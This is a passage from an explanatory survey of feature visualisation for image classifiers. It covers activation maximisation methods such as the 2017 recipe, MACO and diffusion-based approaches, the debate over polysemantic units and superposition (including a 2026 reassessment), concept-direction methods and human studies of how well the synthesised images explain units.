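Inversion shows what information a layer has kept. It has produced five visibly different reconstructions of one photograph from only the 1,000 class scores of a network like AlexNet, and all five give practically the same scores when fed back into the network. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered colours and rough contours even from the class probabilities. A classifier's output therefore contains much more information than the name of the object.

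A second remedy is to shift, turn or rescale the image at random before each step. A checkerboard that lines up with the pooling blocks loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel, while a dog's face keeps its effect. Even small movements suppress much of the noise. But they would also hide a unit's dependence on exact alignment, so the images may make units look more tolerant of these changes than they are.

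The third is to learn what photographs look like. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a generator, a network trained to turn a list of numbers (a code) into a realistic image. They kept the classifier and the generator fixed and changed only the code, using the unit's gradient carried back through both networks. Every image was therefore one the generator could produce. Codes from convolutional layers gave repeated fragments, while codes from a fully connected layer gave whole objects that could almost pass for photographs.

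The generator may add things to such a picture. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the overall structure of their objects did not come from the generator. But they had built the generator from the features of CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and the pictures were best for CaffeNet, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for a 50-layer ResNet. They considered two possible explanations: the generator's poorer fit to the newer networks and the greater depth of those networks.

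### The 2017 recipe

Olah and colleagues used no learned prior, but combined random movements with a change of coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to stripes one pixel wide, and the Fourier transform lists the strength and position of each. The program adjusts this list instead of the pixels, with the waves scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. Fine waves are weak in photographs, so their numbers are multiplied by a smaller scale when the list is turned back into an image. Adam, the optimiser in the recipe, adapts its steps so that all the numbers in the list change at roughly the same rate. If a broad wave has a scale of 1 and a fine one 0.1, the fine wave therefore grows only a tenth as fast in the image, though it can still appear if the gradient keeps increasing it.

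Colours need similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition, a way of factorising a matrix, to replace the three colours with three uncorrelated coordinates.

The search takes 2,560 steps of Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program does the following to the image, in this order:

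1. It adds a border of 16 pixels.
2. It shifts the image at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. It rescales it by a random factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. It rotates it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. It shifts it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. It crops the border away.

In theory, the change of coordinates leaves every peak where it was and alters only the route, so it might only speed up the search. Images kept improving when the search ran for far longer, which supports that view because it shows the search had not reached a peak. But the new coordinates reduced the noise even when all other precautions were off, which suggests that they also influence which peak the search approaches. Olah and colleagues left the question open. They thought the new images looked much better, but noted that differences in settings make a fair comparison difficult.

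The approach still works on many convolutional networks. Zhu and Cangelosi applied a similar method, with 1,000 steps, to three of them, including a ResNet, and to a vision transformer. For the class "ladybug", the images from all four models had red and black spots. The transformer's images were more diffuse, with no clear boundaries between objects.

### Several images for one unit

A single image can mislead even if it is free of noise. For unit 143 in layer mixed4a of GoogLeNet, the recipe produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them had the texture of fur, which suggests that the unit detects this texture instead. Photographs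 that excited the unit supported this interpretation, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

The reward, or diversity term, comes from research on imitating artistic styles. For each image, the program computes a table *G* that records how strongly each pair of channels *i* and *j* in a layer respond at the same places:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \mathrm{layer}_n[x,y,i] \cdot \mathrm{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

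Because the sum runs over all positions, the table describes the textures in an image and ignores where they are. Moving the same eye to another corner would hardly change it. The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of images *a* and *b*:

$$C_{\mathrm{diversity}} = - \sum_{a} \sum_{b \neq a} \frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_a) \cdot \mathrm{vec}(G_b)}{\lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_a) \rVert \, \lVert \mathrm{vec}(G_b) \rVert}$$

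Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two tables, which is 1 when their entries are in the same proportions. Because of the minus sign, the program's score rises as the tables become less similar.

Olah and colleagues warn that pushing the images to differ may add unrelated details, such as eyes, or divide a category in unnatural ways. For a unit that responds to balls, the images mixed footballs, golf balls and tennis balls instead of showing each separately. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) had obtained variety by starting the search from different kinds of real images, which separates the kinds more naturally but ties the result to the dataset. Varied images also reveal a deeper difficulty, which is that some units, such as one that responds to cats, foxes and cars, do not represent a single kind of object.

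### Tuned for the eye

Researchers judged most of these images by eye, and critics can object that researchers adjusted the method until the images pleased people. The 2016 work with the generator is the best evidence for this. Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of penalty weight, step size and number of steps, and kept those that gave the best-looking images, because they regarded interpretable images as the true goal. They also found no correlation between how strongly an image excited a unit and how recognisable it was. A great many images excite any given unit, and in this case human taste decided which of them represented it.

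*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects statements from over a decade of papers claiming that synthesised images show what a network detects. The images would do no harm if they were presented only as pleasing pictures.

These remedies can fairly be defended, because an unreadable image explains nothing and some images contained things that nobody had asked for, such as the arms on the dumbbells. A preference for smooth pictures cannot produce an arm, so the arms presumably came from the network. A generator trained on ImageNet photographs perhaps could produce one, so this defence is stronger for the simpler remedies than for learned priors.

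### MACO: fixing the strength of every wave

By 2023 the 2017 method was failing on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to synthesise images for all 1,000 class scores of a vision transformer, then averaged the images' frequency spectra. High frequencies, which carry fine detail, were far stronger than in real photographs. This had not happened with older networks such as VGG.

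Their method, MACO, makes that impossible. It writes each entry in the Fourier list as $re^{i\varphi}$. The magnitude *r* is the strength of a wave, and the phase φ determines where its crests lie. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, and experiments on human vision have found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO therefore sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and adjusts only the phases:

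$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lvert \mathcal{F}(x) \rvert$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the list of waves back into an image and τ is a random transformation. MACO uses only added noise and a crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. It needs no penalty weight λ and takes 256 steps. It also averages the gradients from all the steps, much as SmoothGrad does, and uses the result to fade out parts of the image that mattered little.

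Fel and colleagues tested the images on six other classifiers. These classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% for the 2017 method. In an experiment with 174 people, only the MACO images significantly improved guesses about which inputs raise a class score.

Fel and colleagues also measured how much the class score falls when images are made to look natural. With all its precautions, MACO reached an average score of 5.12 on a vision transformer. Without the crops and the noise, the score rose to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. For the 2017 method, removing the transformations raised the score from 3.22 to 12.4. The most natural image therefore scores far below the most exciting one, which quantifies the objection about taste. Fel and colleagues concede that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation,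 and that revealing a shortcut may require an image unlike any photograph.

### Real activations and diffusion models

In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) wrote that activation maximisation had made limited progress in recent years, partly because its images are often hard to interpret, and that most of the field had turned to heatmaps. A small revival has followed, much of it based on stronger priors.

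Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, match distributions of activations instead of maximising an activation. They take a set of real images from one class, or a set of patches that excite one unit, and look for an image whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution. They compare distributions by sorting the values. If a channel's activations are 9, 8, 7 and 1 in the new image and 9, 2, 1 and 0 in the real images, the program pulls the 8 towards 2, the 7 towards 1 and the 1 towards 0. This discourages patterns that repeat across the image, because they produce too many high values.

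They then used a 50-layer ResNet to classify the images made for its own classes. It correctly classified 99.9% of the VITAL images, 29.4% of the MACO images and 21.3% of those from the 2017 method. The figure can be low even when the program has maximised the class score, because other scores can rise too. But the MACO figure is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other networks recognised most MACO images from a similar ResNet, so the results evidently depend a lot on the settings.

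Using real images brings back the lawn mower problem. Grass in photographs of birds may activate many channels even if a unit for beaks doesn't use it. Görgün and colleagues therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, but they calculate relevance with a heatmap method, so an unfaithful heatmap produces an unfaithful picture.

Other methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. One of them, DEXTER, searches for a text prompt that produces images that excite the unit. A language model fills in the blanks of a sentence, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates images from that sentence. DEXTER then carries the classifier's gradient back through both models to adjust the language model's input. This produces a readable prompt along with the images, and another model describes in words what the classifier seems to rely on. The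 method can work only if words can describe what the unit responds to.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, make that criticism and leave out the prompt. Their program adds the unit's gradient directly to each step of the diffusion process. It aims to draw images with probability

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the image under the diffusion model, *s*(*x*) is the activation, and β sets the strength of the push. Suppose there were only two images, a common one with *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 and a rare one with *p* = 0.1 and *s* = 2. With β = 1 the rare image's share grows from 10% to about 45%. As β increases, it approaches 100%, and the method turns into a search for the single most exciting image. Zhou and colleagues argue that this single extreme is usually a poor example of what excites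 a unit.

They tested 100 features of a convolutional version of DINOv3, a recent vision network. Each feature was a combination of units that a second network had extracted from a layer, rather than a single unit. Four people rated the images for clarity. At similar levels of activation, images from their method averaged 2.92 out of 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO. They acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural-looking evidence that the network uses.

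MACO has become a component of other tools. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) find the six units that contributed most to a prediction, use MACO to synthesise an image that excites them together, and match that image to a written description. They checked whether such images preserve what led to the original prediction, and found an accuracy of 0.92 for a 50-layer ResNet but only 0.11 for a vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy rose to 0.99 when they replaced its units with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a layer's activity so that only a few features are active at a time.

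### From networks to brains

Activation maximisation took its aim from neuroscience, and neuroscientists have since adopted the method. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe it as a way to make a neuron fire strongly in "an artificial or biological brain". Researchers cannot compute a brain's gradient, so they first train a model to predict the brain's responses and then maximise the predicted response. In 2019 Bashivan and colleagues used this approach to drive cells in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex.

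*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (Shinkle and Lescroart, 2025) extended activation maximisation to the human brain. Shinkle and Lescroart passed film clips through Inception V3, a successor of GoogLeNet, to get about 78,000 numbers per frame. They fitted a linear model that used these numbers to predict brain scans of people watching the same clips. They then optimised images to maximise the predicted response of a small piece of cortex, using 2,500 steps with random transformations and Fourier coordinates, much like the 2017 recipe. For early visual areas, the images showed patches of high contrast in the expected part of the visual field. For an area that responds to faces, they contained eyes and mouths.

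Shinkle and Lescroart then scanned two people while showing them images made for five brain regions. In both, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to those made for other regions, but the difference was statistically significant for three regions in one person and only for the face area in the other. Images based on the average predictions for four people also worked on four other people, with significant differences in three regions.

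Researchers rarely check images of a network's own units in this way. A pattern that only exploited a quirk of Inception V3 would be unlikely to excite a human brain. But Shinkle and Lescroart compared their images only with images made for other regions, so the face area might have responded just as strongly to an ordinary photograph of a face.

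## The unit that responds to cats and to cars: what should be visualised

Channel 55 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e is an awkward case for activation maximisation. The varied images of it in *Feature Visualization* include cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) listed cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs as things it responds to. They called such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things that seem unrelated.

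If a unit has several unrelated jobs, a picture of it explains little. When unit 55 is active on a photograph, we cannot tell from its images whether the network has found a cat or a car, and its signal is just as ambiguous to the later units that receive it. The problem also multiplies from layer to layer. Olah and colleagues point out that when a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

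### Units and directions

At each position in the image, the 832 channels of mixed4e give 832 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in an 832-dimensional space called activation space. A direction in that space is a weighted sum of units. In a layer of two units with activations of 3 and 4, the direction (0.6, 0.8) responds with 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The first unit alone is the direction (1, 0) and responds with 3.

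Activation maximisation works on any direction just as it does on a unit. In *Feature Visualization*, maximising the sum of two units, one for black-and-white images and one for mosaics, produced a black-and-white mosaic. The 832 units are only a few of the infinitely many directions available, so it is fair to ask why anyone should visualise them at all.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) doubted that single units had special meaning. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, they compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that scored highest along random directions in activation space. Both sets seemed equally meaningful, with images sharing a theme such as a shape or a type of animal. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole. But they judged the sets by eye, and people easily find a theme in a handful of pictures.

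Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the eye with a score in *Network Dissection*. They assembled a dataset in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit *k* they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset. They then enlarged its feature map to the size of the image and kept the region above that level, $M_k(x)$. The score compares this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that people had marked for concept *c*:

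$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If the unit's regions cover 100 pixels and the concept covers 80, with 20 in common, the score is 20/160, or 0.125. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size pass it when they share about 8% of their area.

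*Network Dissection* randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to compare units with other directions. A rotation loses no information, so a classifier could do equally well with the rotated layer. Yet the number of different concepts that had a detector fell by about 80%. Training had evidently aligned many concepts with single units. One plausible reason is that the ReLU acts on each unit separately, and so treats the unit directions differently from all others.

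*Feature Visualization* reports an intermediate experience, in which random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. The score from *Network Dissection* is better evidence because nobody could adjust it to get the result they preferred. But it doesn't resolve the question of unit 55, because Bau and colleagues labelled each unit with its best-matching concept, so a unit that responds to cats and cars could be labelled simply as a car detector.

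### Cars among the dogs

*Zoom In* is mostly optimistic. Olah and colleagues proposed that networks consist of understandable features, defined as directions, and that the weights between features form readable "circuits". Their best example was a family of units in layer mixed3b that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Synthesised images and dataset examples both showed curves, and the units responded as expected to drawn curves. When a photograph was rotated, one unit gradually stopped responding as the next in the family started. The incoming weights arranged earlier curve detectors into a curve. Olah and colleagues also wrote a set of weights by hand from their understanding of the algorithm, and the result behaved much like the original.

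This approach did not work for unit 55. Its synthesised images contained eyes, whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which was evidence against the idea that the unit responds to something cats and cars have in common.

Another circuit suggested a reason for the mixing. Layer mixed4c has a unit that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over several units that mainly detected dogs, rather than going to a dedicated car unit. Because the network already had a clean car unit and then seemed to mix its signal with others, Olah and colleagues thought the mixing was in some sense deliberate. They called it superposition and suggested that it lets a network represent more features than it has units.

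This is possible because a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are nearly so. Even two units can hold three features, if their activations may be negative. The features can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which lie 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a later layer that measures all three directions gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns these into the correct values, 1, 0 and 0. When the first two features are present together, the layer gets 0.5 for each instead of 1, and when all three are present they cancel out. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely appear together. Olah and colleagues supposed that cars and dogs are such a pair.

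If superposition is the cause, the network represents cats and cars as separate directions, each spread over many units. The task is then to find and visualise those directions rather than unit 55. Anthropic (2023) came to a similar view of language models, writing that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

### Directions from examples: TCAV

The simplest way to find a direction is to choose a concept and look for the direction that corresponds to it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, and some random images. The program records one layer's activations for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The vector *v* perpendicular to the classifier's boundary points from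 "random" towards "striped".

The program then asks whether moving in that direction would raise a class score. For an image *x* with activations *f*(*x*), the answer is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \nabla h_c\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v$$

where $h_c$ is the part of the network that turns the layer's activations into the score of class *c*. If the gradient is (2, −1) and *v* is (0.6, 0.8), then *S* = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a little more "stripedness" would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive. Almost any set of images gives some direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random images and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from those of random directions.

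Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to the dumbbells that *Inceptionism* had visualised with arms attached. With only 30 pictures of arms, none of which contained a dumbbell, they found that the concept "arm" mattered more to the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. In a more controlled test, they printed captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied how often the captions were wrong. Networks trained on these photographs relied on the captions to different degrees, which the researchers measured by removing the captions and seeing how far accuracy fell. The TCAV scores tracked that measurement closely. Heatmaps did much worse at showing people which concept mattered more. The 50 participants who saw them picked the more important concept 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

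TCAV and *Network Dissection* can test only for concepts chosen in advance, a limitation that *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) criticises. TCAV also shares a weakness with gradient maps, because the derivative is near zero for a concept whose effect has saturated. And because the TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, a concept with a tiny but consistent effect can score 100%.

### Directions without labels: CRAFT and sparse autoencoders

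Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) let the network's own activations supply the concepts. Their method, CRAFT, takes the images that a network assigns to one class, cuts them into patches and records a layer's activations for every patch in a table *A*, with one row per patch. After ReLU, none of these numbers is negative. The program then looks for two smaller tables, also without negative numbers, whose product is close to *A*:

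$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0, \; W \ge 0$$

Each column of *W* is a direction, and *U* records how much of each direction every patch contains. Because directions can only be added, not subtracted, they have to combine like parts, and a person can identify each one from the patches that contain the most of it. If a direction still seems to mix concepts, CRAFT repeats the procedure on an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged them. To rank the concepts, it varies their amounts at random and measures how much of the variation in the class score each one accounts for.

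For example, a 50-layer ResNet classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. A heatmap could show that the network had used the legs and the ground. CRAFT suggested that the network had treated the ground as dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and the legs as the ski trousers of people clearing snow. Fel and colleagues also tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's outputs, and found a significant improvement in two of three scenarios.

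A sparse autoencoder also learns directions without labels, but for everything a layer does instead of for one class at a time. It turns the layer's activations *x* into a longer list of features *f*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *x* from that list with a table of directions *D*. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - D f \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. This fits well with the superposition account, which assumes that there are more features than units and that few features are present in any image. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to divide some of GoogLeNet's polysemantic units into features that each appear to have one meaning.

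Flovik trained one on the last pooling layer of an 18-layer ResNet that distinguished the ten classes of Imagenette. Most classes had a single dominant feature. Activation maximisation for the "golf ball" feature began with noise and ended with round objects that had a golf ball's dimples. Flovik then changed the network itself, reducing each weight of the final layer in proportion to the feature's share in the corresponding unit:

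$$w' = w \cdot \max\big(0, \; 1 - \alpha |c|\big)$$

With α = 2 and a share *c* of 0.3, for instance, a weight shrinks to 40% of its value. Suppressing the "church" feature in this way reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. Suppressing a feature for towers left churches recognisable but made the network miss more petrol pumps, apparently because the network relied on the shape of old, column-like pumps.

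These edits show that the features affect the output, which a picture alone cannot show. They are weaker evidence that the autoencoder had untangled anything. The layer sits just below the class scores, where a good network has already separated the ten classes, so one direction per class is roughly what we would expect. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the features were shared between classes more often and the edits had more side effects.

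In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images to separate healthy nerve cells from cells with one of three Parkinson's mutations. Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two different structures inside a cell, while an autoencoder's features isolated single structures such as the envelope of the nucleus. A simple classifier was right 90.3% of the time using the network's 512 channels, and 88.2% to 89.9% of the time using the autoencoders' features.

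Although the loss of accuracy was small, the autoencoder that Park and colleagues chose for interpretation failed to account for 72% of the variation in the layer's activations. It had a strong penalty on the number of features, with about three active at each position. A version with a weaker penalty missed only 24% but used about 13 features at a time. The cleanest features thus describe much less than the whole layer, and the missing part may be important for other questions.

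### The 2026 reversal

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew that paper's two best-known examples. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition in GoogLeNet, and that units are a good thing to study after all.

Cammarata argues that unit 55 detects a V shape. Gao (高, 2026) describes the evidence in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat all excite the unit, while balls, wheels and round faces push its value down. In GoogLeNet the ReLU hides this negative side, so one has to look at the value before the ReLU. Cammarata's team reached this interpretation by examining both extremes of the unit's value and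 by tuning the synthesis to follow the activations of real images. On this view, the whiskers and fur in the older pictures were artefacts of a search that drifts towards animals because ImageNet contains so many of them.

The same bias led to a misreading of the car circuit. The search for an image that excites the units got stuck in a "dog basin", so the units looked like dog detectors. By following gradients and cutting connections, Cammarata's team found that the units detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera, which is true of both a dog and a car seen from the front. The units pass this signal to later units for cars and for dogs. Superposition would require some later unit to recover the car signal from the combination, and Cammarata found none that did. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

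Cammarata also trained new networks. In the original GoogLeNet, hardly any units in the last layer had been easy to interpret; Gao reports that the estimate at the time was 5%. Cammarata kept the size and the training images the same, but added ordinary architectural improvements of the kind engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He found 99% to 100% of the last layer's units easy to interpret in the resulting network. He blames the old architecture for making units in the late layers hard to interpret, and he thinks weak tools made the problem look worse.

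Superposition also predicts more mixing when units are scarce. Cammarata trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found the units interpretable at every size. In a small network, one unit responds to many kinds of car, while in a large one different cars get their own units. His team also cut layer mixed3b from 480 units to 10 and trained the network from scratch. According to Gao, all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing what had been ten detectors for different angles. The team also reported that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original units, although the method is supposed to separate mixed features.

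Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a unit comes to detect new things during training by building on what it already detects. Gao gives the example of a unit for rapeseed flowers that extends through "yellow" to other yellow things and through "things in flower fields" to dogs. Someone who saw only that the unit responds to dogs and various yellow things would call it polysemantic.

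### How far the evidence goes

Cammarata calls all this an informal essay and a working hypothesis. Its strongest part is the car circuit, because the claim that nothing in the network uses the combination is about connections, which anyone with the weights can check. Losing that circuit matters because the superposition account of GoogLeNet started from it.

The V shape is harder to accept. It accounts for the fronts of cars and for pointed faces, but not obviously for the cat legs listed in *Zoom In*. Whiskers also appear in the synthesised image because they raised the unit's activation, so the unit almost certainly responds to them. Keeping the search close to real images makes cleaner pictures, but it is a stronger prior, which may supply part of the result. A good test would be to present the unit with V shapes drawn on a plain background, like the drawn curves of 2020. An ingenious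 person can find a common property for almost any two objects, so "V-shaped" is an explanation only if it predicts which new images will excite the unit.

The experiment with ten units may be less decisive than it looks. Superposition is supposed to work for things that rarely occur together, and curves and circles occur in almost every photograph, so an early layer is perhaps the least likely place to find it. The 99% to 100% figure comes from a new network. It supports the claim that the old architecture caused the trouble, but anyone explaining the original GoogLeNet still has to deal with its untidy late layers. Cammarata says of those layers only that the worst units he followed in a retrained copy had expanded to cover reasonable neighbouring features.

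Other researchers were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports his objection that it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' workings are understood by anyone, which counts more against the essay's claims about large language models than against those about GoogLeNet.

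Most of the follow-up has concerned language models too. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that their neurons were sparse and could be described concisely. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) replied that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number of them. In one family, the largest model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

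*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) is more directly relevant to the unit that responds to cats and cars. It examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

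Image networks may behave differently, but this suggests that pictures of what excites unit 55 are only half of the evidence, since two very different inputs can serve one purpose later in the network. The other half is the unit's outgoing weights. If later units for cats and for cars both use its signal as a cue to shape, unit 55 has one function. If each depends on other units to determine which of the two meanings applies, unit 55 has at least two.

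## Prediction experiments: how much synthesised images tell people about a unit

If a synthesised image explains a unit, people who have seen it should be better at predicting which new images will strongly activate the unit. Researchers had been synthesising such images for eleven years before anyone measured this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images made with the 2017 method for GoogLeNet. They included dataset examples only as a simple baseline, and were surprised to find that these helped people predict better than the synthesised images did.

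### Choosing between two photographs

In each trial, one side of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly excited a unit, and the other side showed nine that excited it very little. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range. The participant chose the one they thought excited the unit strongly and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. Participants had no time limit and saw the correct answer after every trial. The reference images were either all synthesised or all photographs, and a control condition had none.

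Borowski and colleagues made the task as easy as they could, to find an upper limit on how much the images help. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units from all nine Inception modules. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised images and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. When they were right, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images, and were much more often very confident.

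Guessing alone gets half the trials right, which makes the gap between 82% and 92% accuracy look smaller than it is. If a person knows the answer in a share *k* of the trials and guesses in the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. An accuracy of 82% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 64% of the trials, and 92% to knowing it in 84%.

The second experiment had 23 participants, ten of them experts, and 80 units. It also varied how many references people saw:

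| Experiment | References | Photographs | Synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strong, nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second | nine strong, nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second | one strong | 73% | 64% |

Photographs helped participants more than synthesised images did in every condition. Accuracy with synthesised images was ten percentage points lower in the second experiment than in the first, so the method does not always give 82%. Experts and lay people did equally well, which meant that later studies could recruit participants online. The advantage of photographs also held in most layers, and for units picked by hand because their synthesised images looked easy to interpret. Participants found these units only slightly easier than random ones, and the difference was not significant. The choice of units therefore doesn't seem to matter much, although critics had suspected that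 published pictures made the method look better than it is.

Participants rated how intuitive the synthesised images were on a scale from −100 to +100. The average ratings were roughly neutral, but individual ratings varied widely. A few people said the images were exhausting to understand.

One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the new images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the method is meant to explain responses to natural images. That is a fair reply about prediction, but synthesised images can have other uses, such as exposing a shortcut like the arms on the dumbbells.

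### Covering part of a photograph

Defenders of synthesised images had claimed a more specific advantage, illustrated by the lawn mower example: the images should contain only what matters to the unit. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that people who know the cause of a unit's response should be able to predict the effect of removing that cause.

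They took photographs that strongly excited a unit of GoogLeNet and made two copies of each, covering a square of 90 × 90 pixels in both. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. There were five groups of 50 people, recruited online, and each group saw different references:

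| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Nine synthesised images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthesised images | 66% to 67% |

The people without references probably beat chance by assuming that the main object in a photograph matters more than its background. Synthesised images raised accuracy by only seven points above that level, and photographs raised it by about as much. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that synthesised images isolate causes better than photographs do.

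The blurred photographs make the result harder to interpret. Zimmermann and colleagues blurred everything except the patch that mattered most to the unit, so people could see almost exactly what to look for, yet these photographs helped no more than the other reference images. Perhaps the task is too hard for better references to make much difference.

### Older and newer networks

Both experiments used GoogLeNet, the network for which researchers had tuned the synthesis method. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs for nine networks. They ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network with 89 million. Some had learned from about a million ImageNet photographs and others from 400 million images collected from the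 web. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units.

None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were somewhat harder. This goes against the superposition account, which predicts that larger networks should be easier to interpret because they have more units. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for every network. Synthesised images did worse than photographs in every network where the researchers tested them, which excluded the transformers because there was no accepted method for synthesising the images. The gap was smaller for a ResNet trained to withstand adversarial examples, but photographs still helped far more. The smaller gap fits the idea that adversarial examples are related to the noise in synthesised images.

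The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues changed the task slightly for two ResNets. Instead of taking the two new photographs from the very ends of a unit's range, they took them from slightly further in, at the 99th percentile. A photograph there still activates the unit more than 99 out of 100 others do. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and fell almost to chance with synthesised images. These images had helped people recognise the photographs that activate a unit most, but were little help in predicting its response to less extreme ones.

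### A program in place of the participants

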